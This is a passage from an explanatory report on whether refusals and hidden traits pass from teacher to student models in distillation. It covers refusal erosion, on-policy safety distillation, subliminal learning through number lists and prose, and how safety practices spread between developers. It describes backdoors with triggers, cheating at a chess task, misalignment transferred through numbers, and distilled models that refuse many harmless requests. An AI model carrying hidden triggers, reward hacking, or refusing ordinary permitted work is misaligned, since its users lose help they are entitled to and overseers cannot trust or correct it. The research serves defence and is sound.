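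In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found an even more mixed pattern when they compared models that had learned to reason step by step from a stronger teacher with ordinary chat models of similar size (1.5 to 14 billion weights).

| Measure | Chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests resisted | 80% | 20% |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% |
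| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Personal data leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Questions about events after the training data refused | 24.5% | 8.2% |

Toxicity hardly changed, privacy improved, and stereotyping doubled. The first two rows are odd because the distilled models refused harmful requests much less often but harmless ethics questions much more often, so they hadn't simply become more or less cautious.

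Some of the differences may have existed before distillation, though. One of the distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is based on a mathematics model rather than the Qwen chat model that Kini and colleagues compared it with.

### How refusals get lost

The simplest explanation for why a student model doesn't inherit its teacher's refusals is that a training set built from harmless prompts contains no refusals to copy. This doesn't explain why training on such data also makes the student less cautious than it was before.

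When a student model refuses less after distillation, the most likely cause is erosion of its earlier safety training. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves its answers to recipe questions also shifts its answers to dangerous ones. If all the training examples show an assistant complying, the shift tends to be towards complying. This can happen without a teacher model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a safety-trained model with 1.7 billion weights for one pass through the GSM8K arithmetic problems, and its average unsafe rate on four tests rose from 2.6% to 14.2%.

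Refusals seem easy to erode because they depend on so few words. Li, An and colleagues (2026) observe in *SafeSteer* that Llama 3 8B's safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of its answer. Once the model has begun to comply, that training does little to stop it, so a modest change in how it opens a reply can undo a refusal.

A third mechanism, which explains the refusals in the wrong places, is that the student learns the wording of a refusal without learning when to refuse. The teacher refuses after judging the request, but the saved text usually shows only the refusal. o1-mini reasoned about each prompt before it answered, but Zhang and colleagues' student models weren't trained on that reasoning. A student could as easily learn from the boundary answers to engage with dangerous subjects as to avoid the dangerous part. Kini and colleagues' distilled models refused 32% of harmless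 ethics questions, which would also fit this mechanism, though that study didn't test for causes.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that students magnify a teacher's rare failures, as happens with gender bias in some older distillation work. Their experiment doesn't isolate this effect, which would be hard to tell apart from erosion. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) investigates the related worry that a teacher with damaged refusals can pass the damage on through text unrelated to refusals.

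### Letting the student write and the teacher correct

On-policy distillation addresses these mechanisms more directly. A set of good refusals contains no half-finished harmful answers, so a student trained on it never learns to stop once it has started one. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers during training, and when it starts a harmful one, the teacher's probabilities show what should have come next.

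In SafeSteer, Li and colleagues first built a teacher from the student model itself. They ran the model on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and compared its internal activations to find a direction associated with refusing. When they added this direction to the activations at one layer, at every position in the text, the model refused almost everything, including harmless requests.

Their next step was to find out which words this changes. They had the refusing teacher respond to the harmless instructions and, for the first five to seven tokens of each response, computed for every token v in the vocabulary

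Δ(v) = log [ pₜ(v) / p₀(v) ]

where pₜ is the teacher's probability and p₀ the original model's. A large value means that the refusal direction makes the token much more likely. At each position the 200 tokens with the largest values got one vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes overall became the set S. If the team looked only at the first token, they got openings such as "I" and "Sorry". Looking a few tokens further brought in "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful", which belong to the reason for refusing.

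The student then wrote eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. At every position, training tried to make this sum small:

L = Σ pₛ(v) log [ pₛ(v) / pₜ(v) ], over the tokens v in S only

Here pₛ is the student's probability, and the final loss is the average over all positions and answers. If the sum ran over the whole vocabulary, it would be the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Reverse KL penalises a student heavily for producing text that the teacher would be very unlikely to produce, but doesn't require it to copy the teacher's full range of answers. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives the same reason for using it in safety training, where the aim is to rule out bad answers, not to reproduce every good one.

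Restricting the sum to 50 tokens leaves the rest of the vocabulary mostly alone, with the side effect that each term, on its own, draws the student only part of the way to the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.1. That token's term is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about −0.21. At a student probability of 0.3 it falls to −0.29, close to its minimum, and at 0.8 it is back to zero. This partial pull may be one reason why the student doesn't end up refusing everything.

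The average unsafe rate on seven tests fell from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3 4B and from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. The gains for Llama were smaller, from 5.3% to 4.1% for the 3B model and from 3.8% to 3.5% for the 8B model. Average scores on general tests never dropped by more than 0.8 points. One of those tests compares the students' answers to ordinary instructions with an older model's answers, and the students still won more than 90% of the comparisons, which they couldn't have done if they had copied the teacher's blanket refusals. But the general tests contain few harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and these are harder to handle than ordinary instructions.

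The method is also easy to get wrong. When Li and colleagues chose the 50 tokens from the original model's responses instead of the refusing teacher's, most were formatting, such as line breaks. Llama 3 8B then learned to insert blank paragraphs, and its unsafe rate on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a gentler teacher, again made from the student. Its instructions favour refusing when the prompt is harmful and helping when it isn't. This also reduced harmfulness, without increasing unnecessary refusals. However, *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance breaks down late in an answer that has already gone wrong. In all of these cases, the student is recovering refusals it could already produce. Li and colleagues say that their method wouldn't work on a model fresh from pretraining, which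 has no refusals to amplify.

### On-policy distillation from another model

Tests with a separate teacher address inheritance more directly. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts, with Qwen3 8B as the teacher. In a token-by-token comparison, the student moved towards the teacher on both kinds of prompt. It refused more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones, so it had learned something about when to refuse.

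When they compared whole answers instead, the student refused nearly all the harmless requests, although the teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Strauss and colleagues trace this to the mathematics. They prove that comparing whole answers has the same effect at each token as replacing the teacher's probability p(v) with one proportional to

p(v) × exp(−D(v))

where D(v) measures how much the student's and teacher's continuations would differ after token v. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models soon agree on how one should go. Helpful answers can go many ways. Suppose the teacher would open with a refusal 20% of the time and with an answer 80% of the time, and D is 1 after the refusal and 5 after the answer. The student's training target is then a refusal 93% of the time. Two versions of on-policy distillation, with the same teacher and the same prompts, can therefore produce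 a well-judged student or a useless one.

Shang and colleagues tested whether inherited refusals last. Their teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-weight model whose developers had rewritten the dangerous parts of its pretraining text as safe explanations and refusals. They trained one student on the teacher's text and another on-policy, and gave both ordinary safety examples as well. The students' unsafe rates were 0.3% and 0.2% at first, but rose to 15.5% and 5.2%, respectively, after one round of training on arithmetic problems.

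The choice of teacher mattered as much as the method. With a conventionally safety-trained teacher, the on-policy student ended at 15.8%. The advantage of on-policy distillation was smaller when the student came from a different model family: an on-policy Llama 3 8B ended at 11.9%, against 16.7% with safety fine-tuning alone. The advantage disappeared when at least a fifth of the later training data was harmful. Two students can therefore score the same on a refusal test straight after distillation, even if one will lose most of its refusals at the next update.

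### When to expect refusals in a distilled frontier model

Refusals seem to transfer when the prompts include harmful requests and the teacher plainly refuses them. They transfer best when the teacher can also correct the student's own attempts token by token, on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. Unauthorised distillation from a closed model meets few of these conditions. According to Anthropic, the developers it accuses were seeking coding, reasoning and tool-use abilities. Claude's API also doesn't return the token probabilities that the on-policy methods above rely on. A student trained on such data should gain few refusals, and it may lose some of those it had.

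How much of its refusal behaviour a student model loses depends on what the developer does before and after distillation. If the developer starts from its own base model, that model has hardly any refusals to lose, and the developer can add safety training afterwards. The model's caution would then come mostly from that training, not from the teacher. The order matters, because Shang and colleagues' results suggest that safety training would lose part of its effect if more fine-tuning on mathematics or code followed it.

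The experiments are far from frontier scale. The students have at most 14 billion weights. Most of the teachers are small open-weight models, and OpenAI has since released far stronger models than o1-mini. The training sets in the medical, template, multilingual and DART experiments were also small, with fewer than 30,000 examples each. Larger students might lose less safety, but Zhang and colleagues' extra runs are inconclusive. The unsafe rate rose by 0.9 points for Qwen3 14B, 6.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 8.4 for the older Llama 2 13B.

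Coverage and erosion should carry over to larger models, since both result from training shared weights on a limited set of prompts, but the percentages will probably differ. It's least clear whether a large student would still learn the wording of refusals without learning when to refuse. A more capable model might infer from a few thousand examples what triggered its teacher's refusals, and reasoning traces, where a developer can get them, would sometimes include the reason.

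## Can hidden traits and faults pass from teacher to student?

A student model can pick up a teacher's preferences, and even its willingness to do harm, from unrelated text such as lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and his colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Developers usually check a training set by reading samples or having another model read them, and neither check finds anything wrong with the numbers. The effect is strong when teacher and student start from the same base model. A developer that trains on a competitor's answers normally starts from a different base model, so the effect is much weaker and sometimes undetectable, although ordinary prose can still pass on a preference.

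### The number-sequence experiment

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment and described its steps. The teacher is told that it loves cats in a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. It then continues short lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any completion containing anything but numbers and separators, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the system prompt, and trains on these lists by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then ask the student 50 versions of "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names a cat.

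Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, by Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), later reported a stronger effect in the same Qwen model. With well-chosen training settings, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time after training on 25,800 lists.

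Several controls support the claim that the signal comes from the teacher's trait and isn't visible in the text. Students trained on numbers from the same model without the animal instruction don't acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues also asked other models to find the trait in the lists, and put the lists in a model's prompt as examples instead of training on them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that neither test revealed the animal. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, so the signal there lay largely in the order of the numbers. Almost nothing transferred when they trained Qwen on numbers from an OpenAI model.

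### A theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why sharing a base model helps. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ. The student then takes one small training step, δ, towards the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs. The inner product Δ·δ is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's.

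The proof takes a few lines. Write f(θ) for the model's outputs on the student's training inputs, and J for the matrix of derivatives that gives each output's response to a small change in each weight at θ₀. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by

f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀) ≈ JΔ

The student tries to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of that quantity at θ₀ is −JᵀJΔ. A step against the gradient with learning rate η is therefore

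δ = ηJᵀJΔ

which is the form Zhang and Chen (2026) give in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Taking the inner product with the teacher's own update gives

Δ·δ = ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

because a squared length can't be negative. If the teacher moved by a gradient step on some loss, such as one that penalises it for not preferring owls, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation. The usual loss for text puts another matrix between Jᵀ and J, but that matrix can't make the product negative either.

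Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Weight a controls the strength of its preference for owls, and the next number it writes goes up by 0.5 for each unit of a and by 1 for each unit of b. A teacher and a student start with the same weights. Training then raises the teacher's a by 1, so its number is 0.5 higher than the student's. When the student is trained to match that number, each of its weights changes in proportion to its influence on the number. With a learning rate of η, a rises by 0.25η and b by 0.5η. The student's preference for owls is now slightly stronger, although it was trained only to match a number. Its b has also changed, while the teacher's stayed the same.

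If the student started from other weights, a might lower its number instead of raising it, and matching the teacher would make the student like owls less. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for different base models, but it doesn't rule out transfer, since two models trained on similar text could have some of the same connections.

The theorem also covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a toy experiment designed by Cloud and colleagues. The teacher and student were small networks with ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher was trained to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three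 extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it never saw a digit during training, the student recognised digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

The student's updates pointed slightly towards digit recognition on 78% of the steps. The average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But when Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak bias was therefore enough for the student to learn to recognise digits, because it had the same direction on most steps.

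A shared starting point doesn't guarantee much transfer, since ‖JΔ‖ can be close to zero. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures, then had students copy only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. A small, simple network picked up about 41% of its teacher's confusion. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up almost none, because the change that caused the confusion barely affected their outputs on digits.

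### What the student learns from the numbers

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA fine-tuning, in which a setting called the rank determines the number of added weights. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt named the wolf in 50% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in 13% without it, close to the untrained model's 9%.

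The dependence on LoRA turned out to come from the training settings and data. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank separately, transfer fell steadily from the lowest rank to the highest. A fully retrained student named the cat only 3% of the time after training on 25,800 lists, but it acquired the preference strongly with 500,000. Repeating a small set of lists many times didn't have the same effect as adding new ones. LoRA therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary for it. This also means a large distillation run could produce an effect that didn't appear in a small trial with the same teacher.

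A rival explanation is that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) calculated the average shift that a system prompt about cats causes in the teacher's activations. When they removed this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference for cats. The preference did transfer when they replaced the prompt with the direction alone. In the trained student, a direction closely aligned with the teacher's accounted for more than half of the effect.

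This is good evidence that a steering vector carries many simple preferences, but some later results are hard to explain this way. Blank and colleagues found that steering couldn't produce preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs in Qwen2.5 7B, and that these preferences didn't transfer either, which fits their theory. Feng and colleagues then got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same model by tuning the learning rate at the lowest rank. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of steered teachers imitate a steering vector, while students of prompted teachers don't. Their disagreement with Blank and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups studied mostly different models and measured activations at different points in the text.

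Hadley and Gultepe trace the signal to accidental, meaningless connections in the weights. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. If the signal depended on meaning, for example if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Only a student with the same accidental connections can pick up the preference from the numbers.

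In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for the origin of these connections using Pythia, a family of small research models whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. Early copies could be trained almost perfectly to prefer an animal, but they transmitted little of that preference through numbers. Transfer rose sharply late in pretraining. The ability to transmit a preference developed separately from the ability to acquire one, so some copies were better teachers than students.

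They also tested what in the numbers carries the signal by replacing each number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number to start a list. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo, another family of research models. The shuffling result in GPT-4.1 nano therefore doesn't hold for every model. In some models, a slight excess of certain numbers accounts for much of the transfer, while in others the order of the numbers matters more.

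These explanations mostly address different parts of the process, so more than one can be right. Later evidence has clearly overturned just one of them, the claim that only LoRA produces the effect.

### Does the effect cross between base models?

Most of the direct tests with numbers or filtered answers found little or no transfer between unrelated models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained students on its answers to ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. A student from the same Qwen model became much better at counting letters. One from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 81%, which shows that it could learn the task.

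Blank and colleagues report a more indirect negative result for OLMo and Qwen. They steered each model with its own version of a trait and checked whether this helped it predict the numbers that the other model wrote under the same trait. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This fits the idea that the signal is specific to one model, but they didn't train a student from one family on the other's output, so the result doesn't show what a trained student would do.

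Tang and colleagues trained many more students and found some transfer in every kind of teacher-student pair they tried. They counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than every control student was, then measured how much that probability had risen in those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
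| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

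Chance would very rarely put this many students above the controls, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. But the typical effect is far smaller without one, and the medians leave out most cross-model students, which didn't beat the controls. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia also came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability, though the training did little damage in OLMo.

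Feng and colleagues found the same gap in larger models. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found much weaker transfer across models, even when they gave each student only the lists most strongly linked to the trait in that student.

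The positive and negative results are compatible if the effect usually crosses at a small fraction of its normal strength. Feng and colleagues found a fraction of about one-twentieth. If letter counting crossed to Nemotron at the same rate, the student would gain one or two percentage points, too little to show clearly in a test of 3,300 questions. Dubiński and colleagues also used only 11,000 answers, while Feng and colleagues used a million lists.

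Token probabilities transfer preferences more reliably. Using on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues transferred preferences in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, the teacher assigns a probability to the animal's name at every position, even if the animal never appears in the text. When the team left animal names out of the scoring, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million. A student that learns from a closed model's text doesn't get these probabilities.

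### Phantom transfer through ordinary prose

Prose gives a teacher more ways to pass on a preference. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it give short answers to ordinary instructions. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. GPT-5.1-mini, which was told the target and the method, then rated each remaining answer three times, and they dropped any in which it detected even slight positive sentiment. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity.

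In one comparison, students from three model families trained on 20,000 such answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table shows how often they named the target when asked for a favourite in its category. Students trained on a neutral teacher's answers never named it.

| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

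The effect also transferred from Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1, and from GPT-4.1 to open-weight students. Four of the six rates in the table are well above any that the number experiments produced between model families, so the transfer probably involves something other than accidental connections in the weights.

The most likely explanation is that the text still contains faint clues. Feng and colleagues listed words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" that suggest Catholicism without naming it, and found that about one in 200 answers contained one of them. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, repeated the filtering with the same instructions. It rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained a listed word, compared with 2% of the others. When Gemini filtered a new dataset, students trained on it named Catholicism about half as often at the lowest LoRA rank, and the reduction was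 larger at a high rank.

Phantom transfer therefore seems to rely at least partly on meanings common to all language models, while transfer through number sequences relies mainly on quirks of one base model. Phantom transfer is the main concern when the teacher is a competitor's model, but it's also the one that a better reader could, in principle, detect.

### Weakened refusals, skills and backdoors

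The method that passes on a harmless trait, such as a favourite animal, can also pass on damaged safety training. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* measures how much. The researchers weakened each teacher's refusals by subtracting from its activations a direction associated with refusal, then collected its answers to harmless prompts only, drawn from a pool of 1,000. Each student started from the same model as its teacher, but with the refusals intact. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

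| Weakening of the teacher | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The students in the first row trained on an undamaged teacher's answers to the same prompts, and their results show that the usual loss of refusals from fine-tuning on harmless text explains little here. At the strongest setting, the Qwen student took on 61% of its teacher's loss of safety and the Llama student 32%. The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher was badly damaged, whereas the Qwen students gradually became less safe.

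The evidence that the signal was invisible is weaker. The researchers removed only repetitive or failed answers, so the weakened teachers' remaining answers may have had a noticeably more compliant tone. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's responses in the safety test were degenerate.

Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student through number lists. Liu and colleagues used a teacher with a malicious system prompt to generate the lists, then trained a Qwen student on them. The student gave misaligned answers 30% of the time, although the lists contained neither the prompt nor any harmful sentences.

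Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated behaviour could pass from teacher to student. Besides testing letter counting, they trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. This is a simple backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only after a trigger. They also steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by tampering with the game. In every case, the student started from the same model as its teacher.

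| Behaviour | What the student learned from | Before | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Text of 11,000 unrelated answers | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| French after a female name | Token probabilities for 90,000 number lists | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheating at chess | Token probabilities for 100,000 number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

None of the students answered in French after a male name or no name, so they had learned the trigger as well as the behaviour. Passing on the backdoor through text alone took 4.5 million lists and a teacher made in a different way. The student's rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and had dropped to 8.5% by the last check.

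Some skills may not pass through text. A student trained on the text of its teacher's word lists learned the correct format for answers about an arbitrary mathematical function, but not the function itself. It learned part of the function when trained with token probabilities.

The chess result is the closest of these to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Dubiński and colleagues chose their tasks as measurable substitutes for worse faults, such as scheming or secret loyalty to a person or group, and didn't test deception directly. Their results make it plausible that a conditional fault could pass unnoticed between models with the same base, but a model would have to acquire much more than a habit of answering in French to hide its aims.

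Blank and colleagues note that other researchers have found subliminal learning in code and step-by-step reasoning as well as numbers. The first two are mainly what developers want when they distil from closed models. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which a trait passed between model families through filtered records of agents at work. But such records contain far more meaning than number lists, so a trait could pass through subtle clues, as it seems to in phantom transfer.

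### Filtering the data

Removing harmful or suspicious text from distilled data is still worthwhile, but it can't show that a dataset is safe. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped phantom transfer. In one, they again used GPT-5.1-mini to find suspicious answers, this time with a full description of the attack. This removed answers that sounded British, such as a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", but students still favoured the United Kingdom. In another, they used the same model to reword every answer. They also trained a classifier on samples of the poisoned data, but it identified the right one of five datasets only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

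Evidence is mixed on whether paraphrasing a teacher's outputs stops hidden traits from passing to the student. Hadley and Gultepe cite work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal carrying the trait, while Liu and colleagues cite a study in which traits still passed between copies of the same model. The outcome may depend on whether the signal lies in exact word choices or in meaning that paraphrasing preserves.

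Diluting the data with text from elsewhere seems more useful. Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the proportion of affected answers, not their number: 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The type of prompt also mattered. With 5,000 very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended prompts. Many coding and mathematics problems leave less room for a teacher's traits to show in its answers, so the data that distilling developers mostly seek may carry less of this kind of signal, though nobody has shown that it carries none.

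Another approach is to intervene during training. Liu and colleagues penalised the student whenever its behaviour drifted too far along a direction associated with the trait. This cut misaligned answers from 30% to 6% while only slightly reducing performance on the main task, but they had to know which trait to look for. Kitkana and Arora tried a more general method, which holds the student close to its original behaviour early in training, but it worked poorly. Their student still reached 49% accuracy on digits, compared with 55% without the method.

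A developer also has to test the finished student, because the same data can have very different effects under different training settings. Tests are weakest against backdoors, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never use it. When Draganov and colleagues made their students favour the target only after a password, automated audits found the problem less often than when the preference was always active.

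### What nobody has tested with a closed frontier teacher

A developer that trains its own base model on Claude's or GPT's answers has some protection because the teacher and student come from different base models, and the number experiments suggest that accidental signals would mostly fail to transfer. A developer that distils its own model into another copy of the same base lacks this protection, and the results on refusals and cheating apply most directly to that case.

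Phantom transfer comes closest to testing transfer from a competitor's model, because preferences passed from GPT-4.1, a closed model, to open-weight students. But Draganov and colleagues had instructed the teacher to write favourably about the target for every answer in their main datasets. An accidental fault in a frontier model might affect its prose much less, or only in rare situations. GPT-4.1 also failed to produce an effective dataset in favour of Stalin, possibly because it resisted the instruction. No experiment described here tests whether a student from another family acquires a fault that a closed frontier model already has.

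Large-scale distillation could make transfer stronger or weaker. Feng and colleagues found that more unique data strengthens transfer within a model, and a large distillation run uses billions of tokens. But a developer also mixes that material with other data and often adds reinforcement learning afterwards, which might dilute or overwrite what the student picked up. The studies of weakened refusals and backdoors also covered only one generation of distillation. A weak trait picked up from a competitor's model might spread more easily once the student became the teacher for later models built on the same base.

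## How do safety behaviours spread between competing developers?

Distillation is one of several ways a safety behaviour can spread from one developer's models to another's. Developers also download the same safety datasets, read each other's published rules for how a model should behave, reuse published training methods, and face many of the same customer demands and laws. For refusals, these other routes probably matter more than distillation, because developers who distil without permission mostly collect code and reasoning.

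### Ways to copy a behaviour

A behaviour copied by distillation can pass through several developers' models. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, and that Cursor, which makes programming software, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. Post-training is all the training after pretraining, including the stages where a model learns to refuse requests. If Kimi K2.5 had acquired behaviours from Claude, Inkling could have acquired some of them even if no one at Thinking Machines had prompted Claude.

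With an open dataset, one team queries the closed model and other developers can download the result. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, published WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 92,000 examples. GPT-4 labelled most of them by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. The institute used part of the dataset to train its Tülu 3 models. Training on WildGuardMix passes on some of GPT-4's judgement about what is harmful, and OpenAI cannot see that training in its traffic.

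Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe in ordinary language how each company wants its models to behave, including when to refuse. Both companies published them under CC0, a licence that gives up copyright as far as the law allows. A competitor is therefore allowed to train on Anthropic's description of Claude, even though Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing model on Claude's answers.

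Developers also publish methods for training a model to follow a description of how it should behave. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers, then has a model compare pairs of answers using the same principles, and trains further on the results. In 2024, engineers at Hugging Face repeated much of this with an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. They made one version with Anthropic's principles and another that imitated the style of xAI's Grok, which shows that a developer can copy the method without adopting the same values.

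Customers can push developers towards the same behaviour without any copying. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with everything, which gave every other developer a reason to test for the same fault. But customers sometimes reward flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users asked for the older, warmer model back, and the company restored it for subscribers.

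Laws can also spread safety practices between developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It doesn't prescribe what a model must refuse, so it spreads procedures, such as testing before release, more directly than behaviours. Many developers that follow the leaders fall below the revenue threshold, but they can read the frameworks that the large companies publish.

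### When copying pays

A developer has reason to adopt a competitor's safety behaviour when copying it is cheap and customers or regulators reward it, and reason to drop it when it makes the model less useful. Suppose a small developer is deciding whether its model should refuse to help with cyberattacks. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. The gain is revenue from companies that insist on such refusals, and the loss is revenue from users whose legitimate security questions the model refuses to answer.

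| Situation | One-off cost | Yearly gain | Yearly loss | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develops the refusals itself | 5 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Copies them from open data and methods | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | +1.5 |
| A year later, a rival without refusals lures users away | 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| The same, but keeping the refusals avoids an expected fine of 3 | 0 | 7 | 5 | +2 |

With open data, adding the refusals is worth the cost within the first year. A developer that built its own version could recover the cost within three years, but a company that releases a new model every few months may not plan that far ahead. A year after copying the refusals, the developer has already paid for them, so that cost doesn't affect whether it keeps them. Cheap copying therefore helps a behaviour spread, but the behaviour lasts only if demand continues or a law requires it.

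A developer that considers only its customers and regulators has little reason to copy behaviours that protect the victims of a cyberattack, who are neither. Behaviours that help the paying user, such as inventing fewer facts, should therefore spread more easily than behaviours that protect other people. A developer that distils another's model can also take only what suits its own policy, as DeepSeek allegedly did when it used Claude to write answers that avoid censored topics.

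### The race to the top and its critics

Anthropic hopes to change the incentives developers face by setting an example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a visible safety practice, customers and job applicants favour it, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. The first company then loses its advantage and must find something better. Safety frameworks are the usual example. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

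The sequence fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because the British government was also asking companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Critics object that a company has to build frontier models itself to have this kind of influence, and that doing so speeds up the competition it wants to make safer.

Competitors can also copy a weaker version of a practice, or weaken it later. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If developers adopt clauses like this, one developer's weak safeguards can lead the others to weaken theirs.

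### Demand for models without refusals

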